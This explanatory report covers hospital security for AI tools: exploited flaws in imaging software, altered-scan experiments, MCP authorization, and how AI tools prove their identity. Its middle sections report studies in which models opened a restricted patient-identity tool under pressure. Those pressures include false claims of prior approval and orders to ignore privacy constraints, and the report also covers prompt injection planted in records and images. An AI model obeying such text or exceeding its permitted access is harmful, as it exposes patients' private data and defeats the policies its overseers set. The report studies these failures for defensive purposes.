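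Suriq adds that research groups often run this software on their own workstations or rented cloud servers, where a central IT department doesn't manage the updates. Such a server may hold real patients' scans and be connected to the hospital's archive. The summary of Amazon's findings names only universities as targets and mentions no stolen patient data.

The developers corrected the code on 19 October and published a warning on 18 November, but the first repaired version didn't come out until 22 November. When The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) covered the attack, users still had no fixed release to install. On 23 November, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026), only federal agencies had to act within three days.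 A version released on 25 November fixed two more critical flaws.

Attackers have also exploited an interface engine. In 2023, the security company Horizon3.ai disclosed a flaw, CVE-2023-43208, in Mirth Connect, a widely used engine for HL7 messages. Anyone who could reach an unpatched engine could run commands on it without logging in. CISA added the flaw to the same catalogue in May 2024, which means it had evidence of real attacks. Forged priorities are therefore a practical risk when an AI tool sends reading priorities through such an engine.

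Yaben and colleagues mention two of the best-known attacks on healthcare, the 2024 ransomware attacks on the hospital group Ascension and on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments. Hospitals cancelled procedures, diverted ambulances and went back to paper charts. Neither scanning study traces these attacks to an open DICOM, HL7 v2 or FHIR interface, so the attacks show how much damage an intruder can do but not how often intruders get in through such interfaces.

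### Flaws without a reported attack

Vendors and researchers have found many more flaws in clinical software than attackers are known to have exploited. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued a Class 2 recall, the middle of its three levels, for Intelerad's image archive. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete examinations, and lock out legitimate users. Hospitals could keep using the archive but had to restrict access while Intelerad prepared a fix. Tight permissions for each AI tool would have offered little protection, because someone with administrator access may be able to change them.

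Two recalls of GE HealthCare products involved login systems. One covered a version of its Centricity image viewer that could expose users' credentials on the workstations where they used it (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The other covered 24 CT systems in the US with a flaw in how a connected server checked logins. The FDA attributed that flaw to the software's design (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). It affected servers that customers received through a particular subscription arrangement, so a hospital could have configured its scanner carefully and still had the problem.

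CISA's *Philips Vue PACS (Update A)*, an advisory on another image archive, includes a much simpler flaw among those it lists, default credentials, which are a login that comes with the product and that the hospital may never change. An attacker who used it could reach the archive's database.

In 2024, researchers at the security company Tenable examined Azure Health Bot, a Microsoft AI service that healthcare organisations use to build chatbots for patients. The bots can fetch data from outside systems, and the researchers misused this feature to obtain access tokens for Microsoft's own infrastructure. With these tokens they could see resources belonging to other customers. The bot used a service identity with much wider access than it needed to fetch data for a single customer. Microsoft fixed the flaws, and Tenable knew of no attacker who had used them.

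AI models now find such flaws for defenders too. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide. Google didn't name the vendor. That makes the flaw harder to attack before a fix is available, but hospitals can't tell from the announcement whether they are affected.

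### Experiments with altered scans

In an experiment reported in *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a generative model to add or remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans. They then gave three radiologists 70 altered and 30 genuine scans.

When radiologists didn't know that a model had altered the scans, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had an added tumour. When the model had removed a tumour, they judged 94% of the patients to be healthy. Even after they were told about the alterations, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. An AI model for lung cancer screening misdiagnosed every altered case.

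The group also tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they planted a small device between a CT scanner and the rest of the network, and used it to intercept and change scans on their way to the archive. They scanned a medical dummy, so no patient received a false result.

The experiment combined a realistic break-in with a convincing forgery, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. The attacker needed access to the hospital's building or network, and a criminal with that access can usually make money more easily by stealing data or demanding a ransom. The experiment also tested only three radiologists, who had no earlier scans or other records that might have contradicted the images.

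Brüggemann and colleagues describe two other demonstrations of tampering. In 2018, a team intercepted and changed HL7 v2 messages, and in 2019, a researcher built a file that was both a valid DICOM image and a working Windows program. Neither Brüggemann and colleagues nor Yaben and colleagues cite a real case in which an attacker altered a patient's scan to change a diagnosis.

The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a hospital would have trouble noticing one. Without a digital signature, there is no proof that a scan is the image the scanner produced, and a convincing forgery looks like any other scan. According to Brüggemann and colleagues, Mirsky's group concluded that encryption and digital signatures were the most effective defences. If scanners signed their images, an AI tool could check the signature before analysing an image, provided the router had not changed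 the file on the way.

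## What changes when the AI tool chooses its own requests?

The pulmonary-embolism tool runs the same calculation on every chest CT that the router sends it, and no request could make it open a psychiatrist's notes. By contrast, when a doctor asks an agent a question, its language model chooses which records to open, in what order, and when to stop. The hospital therefore has to grant permissions before anyone knows what the agent will request.

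### How an agent works through a record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each agent had 14 tools. Some searched a FHIR server for diagnoses, laboratory results, clinical notes and other records, while others created prescriptions, referrals, appointments and messages. The average task took 27 tool calls.

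The agent saw only what its searches returned, and each result could change what it looked for next. A low blood count, for example, might lead it to the iron tests and then to an old endoscopy report. The best model completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 28% on all three attempts. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the variation between attempts suggests that a hospital can't tell from one test run which records an agent will open on the next.

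Liu and colleagues ran each task on a separate server that, unlike a hospital's EHR, held only the relevant patient's record, so an agent couldn't open another patient's record by mistake.

Many healthcare organisations already use agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials who work on security and AI strategy in healthcare. Of their organisations, 28% had agents in routine use and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey also found that 72% of the officials knew of AI tools or agents that people had deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The digital security company Imprivata sponsored the survey and stands to gain if hospitals worry about this. The 72% figure also doesn't show how many unapproved tools there were or what they could reach, since it would include an official who knew of only a single transcription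 app.

Even a transcription app can do harm, though. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The assistant worked as designed, but the hospital had never decided whether to allow it in the meeting.

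### A tool call, step by step

Agents often reach their tools through MCP. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as involving a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user sees, the client is the part of the host that handles connections, and the server is a separate program that offers tools.

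Suppose a doctor asks an agent why a patient is breathless. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the exchange goes like this:

1. The client requests the server's list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs the tool needs. A tool that searches laboratory results might need a patient identifier and a type of test.
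3. The client gives the list to the model along with the doctor's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the server a tool call with the tool's name and inputs.
5. The server turns the call into a FHIR search, runs it and returns the result.
6. The client adds the result to the text the model has already read. The model then picks another tool or answers the doctor.

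The model produces text that names a tool, and ordinary software runs or rejects the call, so the model never connects to the hospital's systems itself. A hospital can therefore block a call at several points: the client can require the doctor's approval, the MCP server can reject the call, and the FHIR server can refuse the search.

The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. A doctor who had to approve 27 calls for one question would soon stop reading them, so approval is more practical for the few calls that change something.

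The server may also leave out of its list any tools that the caller's token doesn't permit. A model is much less likely to call a tool that isn't listed. But a faulty or hostile client could still send the name of a hidden tool, so the server also has to check permissions on each call.

As of mid-November 2026, the latest version of MCP listed on the blog of Model Context Protocol (2026) was dated 28 July. This version removed the opening handshake between client and server. Instead, each request includes the client's name and version, which the client fills in itself. Like an AE title, this name is useful in a log but doesn't prove the client's identity. The request's header now also includes the tool's name. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this lets a gateway, a program between client and server, authorize requests without reading their contents. A hospital could use such a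 gateway to block every call to a prescribing tool, even if the MCP server behind it had no such rule.

### One credential for every user

An MCP server for patient records usually sits in front of a FHIR server. The FHIR server treats the MCP server as another client, so the MCP server needs its own credentials.

Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs*, built an assistant of this kind with an open-source MCP server. A configuration file holds the FHIR server's address and the access credentials. The user chooses a role (clinician, caregiver or patient), and the assistant adjusts its language to suit, but it uses the same credentials for every role. The records were synthetic, so this did no harm. In a hospital, the same design would give a patient's session as much access as a doctor's unless another part of the system checked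 the user's identity.

The MCP server could avoid this by forwarding the doctor's token to the FHIR server, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it. A token should work only at the service it was meant for, because otherwise any server that received it could use it elsewhere. The MCP server must instead obtain a second token from the authorization server that protects the FHIR records. It can get a separate token for each doctor, which preserves the limits on what that doctor may see but requires the developer to build a second login. Or it can use one service account for everybody, which may take only a line of configuration.

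The second option is tempting. In November 2025, *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) criticized the protocol for having no standard method for the second login at the time. It showed that the official MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took a single token or key from their settings. None of these products is medical. A single key is reasonable if one person runs the server for their own account, but it becomes a problem when a whole department uses the same server.

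When users share an account, the FHIR server cannot set permissions for each user or log which user made a request, so the MCP server has to do both.

Zhou and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues, who found that MCP servers commonly store the authorization from one tool call and reuse it for later ones, regardless of who is calling. In a hospital, one doctor's question could then run with another doctor's access.

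But separate logins are practical. Of the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, 81 obtained access to an outside service on the user's behalf. None of these works includes a count of hospitals that use a shared account. The US government page *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes identity, authorization and delegation for MCP as "still evolving".

### What the authorization rules require

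Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a developer can comply with the protocol and still offer tools to anyone who connects. The authorization rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own computer. These servers take their credentials from that computer's settings.

A remote server that uses authorization should follow OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard behind SMART on FHIR. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of a file that identifies the authorization server. The reply usually also lists the scopes the client will need. As in a SMART launch, the user then approves the access and the client receives a token.

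As in SMART, one server issues the tokens and another checks them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the MCP server checks the tokens and also applies its own local policy.

The client must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other server. The client must also protect the login with PKCE and stop if the authorization server doesn't support it.

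The rules on least privilege are less strict. A client should request only the scopes it needs. If a tool call needs more, the server should refuse it and list the missing scopes. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones.

This makes sense for an office assistant that needs to save a file. But when a clinical agent is refused access, it can respond by requesting wider access, and its permissions can grow during a conversation. The authorization server can still reject these requests. But if it approves them automatically, or a busy doctor approves them without checking, starting with a narrow token offers little protection.

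MCP also has no scopes for clinical data. Its examples concern reading and writing files. The hospital or vendor has to define scopes for the MCP server and match them to the SMART scopes on the FHIR server behind it. If the MCP scope covers one patient but the MCP server's FHIR token covers all patients, only the MCP server's software prevents the agent from accessing other patients' records.

### Authentication on real MCP servers

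In 2026, Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to look for MCP servers. They found 28,715 possible addresses, sent each one an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The researchers looked at a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were for tests or demonstrations and seemed to hold nothing sensitive. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, which gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

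The group then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 115 of them, automatic registration, which lets a new client sign itself up without anyone's approval, was flawed. Most of these servers accepted any return address the new client gave. An attacker could therefore register a program, trick a user into approving it and receive that user's access. On 81 servers, the group could leave out PKCE or weaken it. On 72, the approval page didn't show the user where the authorization would go.

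Zhou and colleagues could test only MCP servers that offered automatic registration, the feature where they found the most flaws, so these figures don't describe MCP servers in general. They also had to exclude 316 servers that may well have been safer, because strict company access controls protected them. The most common flaw doesn't arise if a hospital registers each client by hand. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages automatic registration in favour of another method, although the old one still works.

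The servers weren't specifically clinical either, and a scan from outside can't find those behind a hospital's firewall. The study is better evidence about developers' habits. MCP had no authentication requirements when it appeared in November 2024 and adopted OAuth the following March. Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented just enough of OAuth to make their connections work.

### Do agents fetch data they don't need?

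Even with perfect authentication, an agent can open records irrelevant to its task. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) reports how often this happened in 374,000 trials with five language models and the records of 100 synthetic patients.

Each model had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifying details. The third, the identity tool, returned the patient's name, date of birth, address, social security number and similar data. Its description stated that it was restricted and that the model should use it only when a task required such details.

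Five of the models' nine tasks needed no identifying data: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four, such as confirming a date of birth, required it.

The researchers varied two other things. The first was the policy in the model's standing instructions, which had four levels:

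- encouragement to gather everything with every tool;
- no policy;
- an instruction to access identifying data only when strictly necessary;
- a formal institutional policy that named the identity tool as restricted.

The second was how the user framed the request. One of the seven versions was a plain request. In the other six, the user added pressure by claiming to be a senior auditor, demanding a particular data format, declaring an emergency, telling the model to ignore privacy constraints, telling it to pull up the full chart first, or claiming that someone had already approved every tool call.

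Lee and colleagues used invented identifying details, which they could search for in the model's final answer. They counted a case as silent access if the model had used the identity tool but none of these details appeared in its answer. The table gives results for the five tasks that needed no identifying data. The first two columns of figures average the three levels without the encouragement to gather everything.

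| Model | Used the identity tool | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no policy, GPT-5.5 used the identity tool unnecessarily in 0.51% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Policy made a large difference to the other three models. When the instructions encouraged them to gather everything, they used the tool in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials, depending on the model. Under the strictest policy, they used it in 1.3% to 6.7%.

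The claim of prior approval was the most effective pressure, though the user offered no evidence for it. Without the encouragement to gather everything, it led these three models to use the identity tool in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. In one trial, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the policy restricted the tool, then treated the user's statement as overriding the policy. A hospital could cause this by accident, for example if an administrator wrote "all steps in this workflow are approved" into a template.

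Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from requests that either claimed approval or told the model to override its instructions. Claims of approval accounted for most of it with DeepSeek and Qwen, while orders to ignore privacy constraints accounted for almost all of it with GPT-OSS-120b.

An instruction to access identifying data only when strictly necessary also led Claude Opus 4.8 to leave out 15.4% of the calls that its tasks required. An agent that fails to check a date of birth may attach a result to the wrong patient, so a hospital should test whether a policy blocks necessary access as well as unnecessary access.

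The identifying data didn't clearly improve the answers. When another model graded the answers for completeness, scores didn't differ overall between trials with and without the data, though a second grader agreed with the first only moderately. Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary calls by the three weaker performers left no identifying data in the answer. A hospital that reviews only its agent's answers would miss these calls, so it also needs a log of them.

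### Checking each call before it runs

Lee and colleagues also tested gates, which are checks that approve or block each call before it runs. They had three different gates judge the same 5,188 calls to the identity tool, all of which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of those calls, 1,356 were unnecessary.

| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
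| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials. DeepSeek's checks of its own calls cut that rate to about 0.02%, and the other two gates cut it to zero.

The results are encouraging, but the test was easier than hospital use would be. The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly because it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifying data, and the two models' instructions included the same criterion. In a hospital, someone would have to write that criterion for hundreds of kinds of task, and many questions from doctors wouldn't fit any of them. The researchers also used only plain and urgent requests to test whether necessary calls were blocked, so the rate of that error under other kinds of pressure is unknown.

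DeepSeek's wrong approvals all came from requests containing instructions to ignore privacy constraints. The same words that had led the model to propose a call sometimes led it to approve the call too. This is a good reason to use a different model as the gate or, where the type of task is known, a gate that doesn't use a model.

### What the silent-access study leaves open

The records were synthetic, and the tools answered every request, whereas a real FHIR server might have refused some. The neat separation between identifying and clinical data is also unrealistic, because doctors' notes often contain names. Clinicians did not review the researchers' decisions about which tasks needed identifying data.

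The researchers tested three of the models with five wordings of the requests but, because of cost, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with only one. These two models did best, but there is less evidence for their results than for the others. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the table is not a fair ranking.

Each trial concerned a single patient, and the unnecessary data was that patient's own, so the study can't show how often an agent would open other people's records. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because the US minimum-necessary rule exempts treatment, and Lee and colleagues describe their own test as stricter.

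All the pressure came from the user. The researchers didn't test what happens when misleading text is in the record itself.

### When a record contains instructions

A language model receives the hospital's policy, the doctor's question and the results of its tool calls as one long text. Developers train models to give the most weight to the policy, then to the user's words, then to the contents of documents. But this ranking is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces. Text in a record can therefore work as an instruction even though the hospital meant it only as data, which is called prompt injection.

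Many people can put text into a patient's record. A patient can send a message through a portal or upload a letter, and another clinic can send a referral. An image can also contain text, either in the picture itself or in the description fields of a DICOM file. A person can write text that reaches the agent without having an account on the system the agent uses.

The older interfaces make this easier. An HL7 v2 receiver that accepts messages from any sender also accepts whatever comments they contain, and an archive that lets unknown systems store images will store images with writing on them. Strange text in a comment field is mostly harmless when only people read it, but an agent might act on it.

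The pulmonary-embolism tool isn't vulnerable to this. A forged scan can fool it, as Mirsky and colleagues showed with altered lung scans, but the worst result is a wrong finding for one patient. An agent that follows planted text can also misuse its tools. If it can read notes and send messages, as the agents in PhysicianBench could, a sentence in one document might lead it to send private data to someone outside the organization. If it can write orders, that sentence might lead it to change a prescription.

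In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted text can change what a model reports about a medical image. They made 594 attempts on four models that accept images and text: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four were vulnerable. Some instructions were embedded in the images in a form that people would not easily notice, and these still led to harmful output.

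These models date from 2024, so the results are poor evidence of how often today's models would fail. The results do show that a doctor can't rely on spotting the planted text. The models had no tools, so the only harm they could do was give a wrong answer. Neither this experiment nor the silent-access study measured how often planted text leads a clinical agent to open or change records it shouldn't.

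Bettelheim reports that security experts warn an outsider could take over a physician's agent this way and use it to look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. The article gives no example of this happening in a hospital.

### Instructions reduce misuse, permissions limit it

Lee and colleagues found that a written policy prevented most unnecessary access, but it sometimes failed when someone pushed against it, which is when a hospital needs it to work. A permission outside the model doesn't depend on how the model interprets anyone's words. If the MCP server had refused all calls to the identity tool during the five clinical tasks, the agent would not have gained access in any trial, whatever the user claimed. Lee and colleagues recommend a version of this as the first layer of protection. Where a hospital can classify tasks, they say it should not give the agent the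 tool at all.

Such a limit is useful even with the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the identity tool unnecessarily in 14,000 trials, but those trials included no planted text, and a vendor may replace the model without the hospital noticing. If the model behaves well, the limit does little harm, since it blocks only calls that the model wouldn't have made.

Access is harder to control when the hospital can't classify the task, as with the question about the breathless patient. The hospital can still restrict the agent, and the MCP server's own credential, to reading that one patient's record. Within the record, it has to rely on the model's judgement, perhaps with a second model as a gate. The gate can also be exposed to planted instructions. In the study, the gates saw the user's request and the first model's reasoning, so they would read any planted instruction quoted in that reasoning.

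## How should an AI tool prove its identity?

A hospital can limit a tool's permissions only if its servers can identify the program making each request. A name doesn't prove identity, because any program can send another's AE title or put another's name in the sender field of an HL7 v2 message. The tool needs a credential that other programs don't have.

The simplest option is a shared secret, such as a password or an API key, which is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests. Both sides hold a copy, so a thief can steal it from either. A key pair avoids this because only the tool holds the private key, which it never sends to anyone. The tool signs data with the private key and gives out a matching public key, which others can use to check the signature but not to forge one.

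A certificate is a file that links a public key to a name. It includes an expiry date and the signature of a certification authority (CA), an organisation or hospital department that has checked who owns the key.

### Certificates at both ends of a DICOM connection

When the pulmonary-embolism tool sends a result to the archive over TLS, the two machines set up an encrypted connection before the DICOM association begins. The archive presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key. On most websites, the visitor's computer presents no certificate in return. In mutual TLS, the archive also requests a certificate from the tool and refuses the connection unless the tool presents one that the archive trusts.

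NEMA's current TLS profile for DICOM requires servers, meaning the machines that receive connections, to support mutual TLS. It only encourages clients to do so, and a hospital may switch mutual TLS off. An AI tool can therefore conform to the profile if it can check the router's certificate when scans arrive, even if it has no certificate to present when it returns results. A hospital that wants proof of the tool's identity has to ask the vendor for a client certificate, then set the archive to require one.

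Without that requirement, encryption doesn't keep strangers out. Brüggemann and colleagues found 410 DICOM endpoints that supported TLS, and 66 of them answered a connection test from the researchers' scanner. Another 111 of the 410 connections used TLS 1.0 or 1.1, both older than NEMA requires. In 95 cases the certificate was self-signed, so no CA had vouched for it. That isn't always a fault, because the other machine may have a copy to compare it with.

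Eichelberg and colleagues describe two ways for an archive to decide which certificates to trust. It can keep a list of individual certificates, or it can trust every certificate issued by certain certificate authorities (CAs). The second is easier to run because a new device needs no change at the archive. But the archive may then accept any machine with a certificate from the hospital's CA, including an infusion pump.

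Even over an encrypted connection, the tool still fills in its own AE title. Unless the archive links each certificate to a title, a fracture tool could connect with its own certificate and then use the pulmonary-embolism tool's title.

Developers of AI tools can get the necessary software easily. DCMTK supports the current profile by default, and dcm4che's open-source archive can use TLS for DICOM, HL7 v2 and web connections. In 2020, however, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that very few scanners supported encryption, largely because hospitals had little reason to ask vendors for it. A hospital can avoid this problem on the connection between a router and an AI tool, since both run on ordinary computers.

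### Adding a user's identity

A certificate identifies a machine or program. To identify a user as well, the tool can include an optional field in its association request, a feature called User Identity Negotiation. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.7 2026a* (2026) lists five forms:

- a username alone, which proves nothing;
- a username and password, which anyone watching the network can read unless the connection uses TLS;
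- a Kerberos ticket, which shows that the hospital's login system has recognised the user;
- a SAML assertion, a signed statement about the user from a login service;
- a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text that can be the same token a web server accepts.

Each association can carry only one such identity. If a tool is working for a doctor, the hospital could identify the tool by its certificate and the doctor by this field. The pulmonary-embolism tool works without a user, so its certificate is enough.

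The main weakness is that an archive without this feature ignores the field and accepts the association anyway. The tool can request confirmation and disconnect if none arrives, but an intruder would stay connected. NEMA's password profile does require the archive to reject the association if the login fails. A hospital can test this by connecting with a wrong password, and then with none.

Software libraries have long supported user identities, but this doesn't guarantee that a product checks them. DCMTK has handled them since 2008, according to its *Howto*, yet *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, a 2016 white paper, reports that systems did not often send them. pynetdicom's *UserIdentityNegotiation* covers all five forms of identity but leaves the check to whoever builds the server.

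Buyers can look for these features in a product's conformance statement, where the vendor declares which parts of DICOM the product supports. The template in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2024c* (2024) has a table for the forms of user identity, and the one in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2026c* (2026) has another for TLS settings.

### Web-based DICOM behind OAuth

DICOMweb is a version of DICOM that sends images over ordinary web connections, so a tool can present an access token just as it would to a FHIR server. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.18 2024c* (2024) places access control outside its scope and doesn't define how the tool gets a token, so vendors add OAuth themselves. In *DICOM PS3.2 2026b* (2026), NEMA asks them to describe their method, including how the product stores credentials and how an administrator withdraws them.

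Few tools can use this route yet. In *SMART Health IT Comments on ASTP Diagnostic Imaging Interoperability RFI*, Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2026) told ASTP, the US government's health IT office, that most apps have no automated way to get images. They list AI processing among the uses that need one. They propose that a developer register a tool once, with the EHR, and that imaging systems rely on the EHR to identify it.

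*SMART Imaging Access*, a draft specification from the Argonaut Project, shows how a tool could prove its identity. The tool gets one token and uses it for both records and images. The imaging server sends the token to the authorization server, which returns the tool's client ID, the granted scopes and whether the token is still valid. This identifies the tool but not which studies it may see, so the imaging server has to get that information elsewhere.

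The draft is at version 0.1.0, and the Argonaut Project lists only one implementation, a reference system for developers. The draft also leaves out uploads for now, so the pulmonary-embolism tool could fetch a CT this way but would have to return its result by another route.

### HL7 v2 and gateways for old devices

HL7 v2 has no suitable login for a program, so the hospital has to protect the connection that carries the messages. Mutual TLS works for this much as it does for DICOM. Brüggemann and colleagues found only two HL7 v2 systems that supported TLS, but both had secure settings.

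A certificate proves which machine is at the other end of the connection, but not that the sender's name in the message is correct. If the tool sends a reading priority through an interface engine, the receiving system receives only the engine's certificate. The engine is the last system that can check the tool's certificate, so it should compare that certificate with the sender field and reject the message if they don't match.

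Old devices that can't use certificates can connect through a TLS gateway, as with DICOM. But the gateway presents its own certificate, so any machine that someone plugs in behind it gets the same identity. A separate gateway for each device would let the receiver tell the devices apart by certificate, at extra cost.

Eichelberg and colleagues also describe a gateway that signs each image from a scanner before forwarding it. This protects the image as well as the connection, because systems that receive the image later can check the signature.

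### How a background service logs in to a FHIR server

A background service has no doctor to launch it, so it has to prove its identity alone. Under SMART Backend Services, it does this with a key pair. HL7's *Client Authentication* sets out the method, which would work like this for the fictional sepsis tool:

1. The vendor creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address. The hospital registers that address and gives the tool a client ID.
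2. When the tool needs records, it writes a short statement about itself, in the form of a JWT, and signs it with the private key.
3. It sends the statement to the authorization server, along with the scopes it wants.
4. The server gets the public key from the registered address, checks the signature and the statement, and confirms that the hospital has approved those scopes.
5. The server returns a short-lived access token.

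The statement, which HL7 calls an authentication JWT, contains five items of information, or claims.

| Claim | What it contains | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The tool's client ID | Names the program that signed the statement |
| `sub` (subject) | The same client ID | Names the program that wants to log in |
| `aud` (audience) | The web address where the server issues tokens | Stops anyone from using the statement at another server |
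| `exp` (expiry) | A time no more than five minutes ahead | Limits how long a stolen statement is useful |
| `jti` (identifier) | A value that the tool never reuses | Lets the server reject a second use |

The first two claims match because the tool is both the issuer and the subject of the token. In HL7's example, both claims contain the web address of a service that monitors bilirubin results.

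The tool may also include the address of its public key. The server must reject any address that differs from the registered one, because an intruder could otherwise sign with their own key and supply its address.

Proving identity with a private key is safer than using a shared secret. The hospital's server stores nothing that a thief could use to log in as the tool. The private key never crosses the network, and someone who copies a used signed statement can't reuse it at that hospital or any other. By contrast, anyone who gets a copy of a fixed API key, such as from a log or settings file, can use it until somebody replaces it.

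People also take shortcuts with shared secrets. In *Identity Server Authentication*, a set of developer notes for a DICOM web server, each test program's secret is the same as its name. The notes limit this to local and test environments, but people sometimes copy test settings into live systems.

Even when a tool uses a key pair, anyone who can edit the page where the vendor publishes its public keys can add a key and log in as the tool at every hospital that relies on the page. HL7 still strongly prefers publishing keys this way to sending them directly to hospitals, because the vendor can replace a key without asking each hospital to act.

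An intruder could also steal the access token. A record may contain a link to another server, and HL7 warns services not to send the token when following such links. HL7 also advises against refresh tokens, which are longer-lasting credentials for getting new access tokens. The tool doesn't need them because it can sign a new statement at any time.

### Registration across many organisations

A vendor whose tool reads records from 300 organisations might have to register it 300 times. Unified Data Access Profiles (UDAP) lets programs register automatically with certificates. ASTP's *Client Application Management* describes it as an alternative to manual registration at every data source.

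eHealth Exchange's *TEFCA Policy and Tech Update* (2025) describes a test in July 2025. The program created a "software statement" describing itself, sent it to a server and received a client ID. The server can check such details against the program's certificate, so nobody has to approve each registration by hand.

UDAP is now part of TEFCA, a US framework for exchanging records between health networks. HL7 states that its UDAP guide has been mandatory for everyone using FHIR under TEFCA since 1 January 2026. The current procedure took effect on 8 March, according to ASTP's *TEFCA from A to Z* (2026). The Sequoia Project's *SOP* (2026) gives the example of an emergency department requesting records from a patient's primary care provider. These requirements don't show how many organisations comply. The guide is still changing. HL7 published a second edition in December 2025 (HL7, 2025), and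 its *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization* (2026) is a ballot version for international use.

The certificate may not be specific enough to identify an AI tool. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Facilitated FHIR Implementation Guide* (2022), an early draft, uses it to identify the operator, meaning whoever controls the program. A hospital could then confirm which company sent a request but not which of the company's AI tools made it. A hospital that connects one tool to its own server can register it by hand, so it has little reason to use UDAP.

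| Design | What it proves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS for DICOM or HL7 v2 | The other machine holds the private key for a trusted certificate | Certificates to issue and renew at both ends | The certificate expires, or the server trusts too many others |
| User Identity Negotiation | Who the user is, except with a bare username | Support in both products and a login system behind them | The archive ignores the field |
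| DICOMweb with OAuth | The authorization server issued the token to a registered tool | A link between the imaging and authorization servers | Someone steals the token and uses it before it expires |
| Gateway for an old device | The message came through the gateway | An extra computer to maintain | Another machine connects behind the gateway |
| SMART Backend Services | The program holds a registered private key | Secure key storage and a key page | An intruder takes over the tool or the key page |
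| UDAP | A trusted CA vouches for the operator | Membership of a shared certificate scheme | The certificate doesn't distinguish the operator's tools |

### One identity for each installation

Each AI tool should have its own identity, and so should each installation of it, because those that share an identity also share permissions and are logged under the same name. If a vendor's test copy uses the live copy's key, someone who breaks into a developer's laptop may be able to write to real patients' records. If all the vendor's customers share a key, a theft at one hospital endangers the others. The SMART method gives the tool a client ID at each hospital, but the vendor could still use the same key pair everywhere, so a hospital should ask for one of its own.

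**The model's version usually belongs in the log and the result, not in the credential.** The archive can verify only that the tool holds the certificate's private key, and the same key works whichever model the vendor installs. A certificate that says "version 4.2" therefore doesn't prove that the tool is running version 4.2. The vendor would also need a new certificate for every update, and if someone forgot to replace the old one, it would name the wrong version.

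A hospital should make an exception when two versions run side by side, and give each its own identity. If it tests a new version silently while the old one remains in use, the two need different permissions, because the new one shouldn't move scans up the reading queue. Even then, the version recorded in a log is only the vendor's claim unless the hospital runs the model itself and can check the file.

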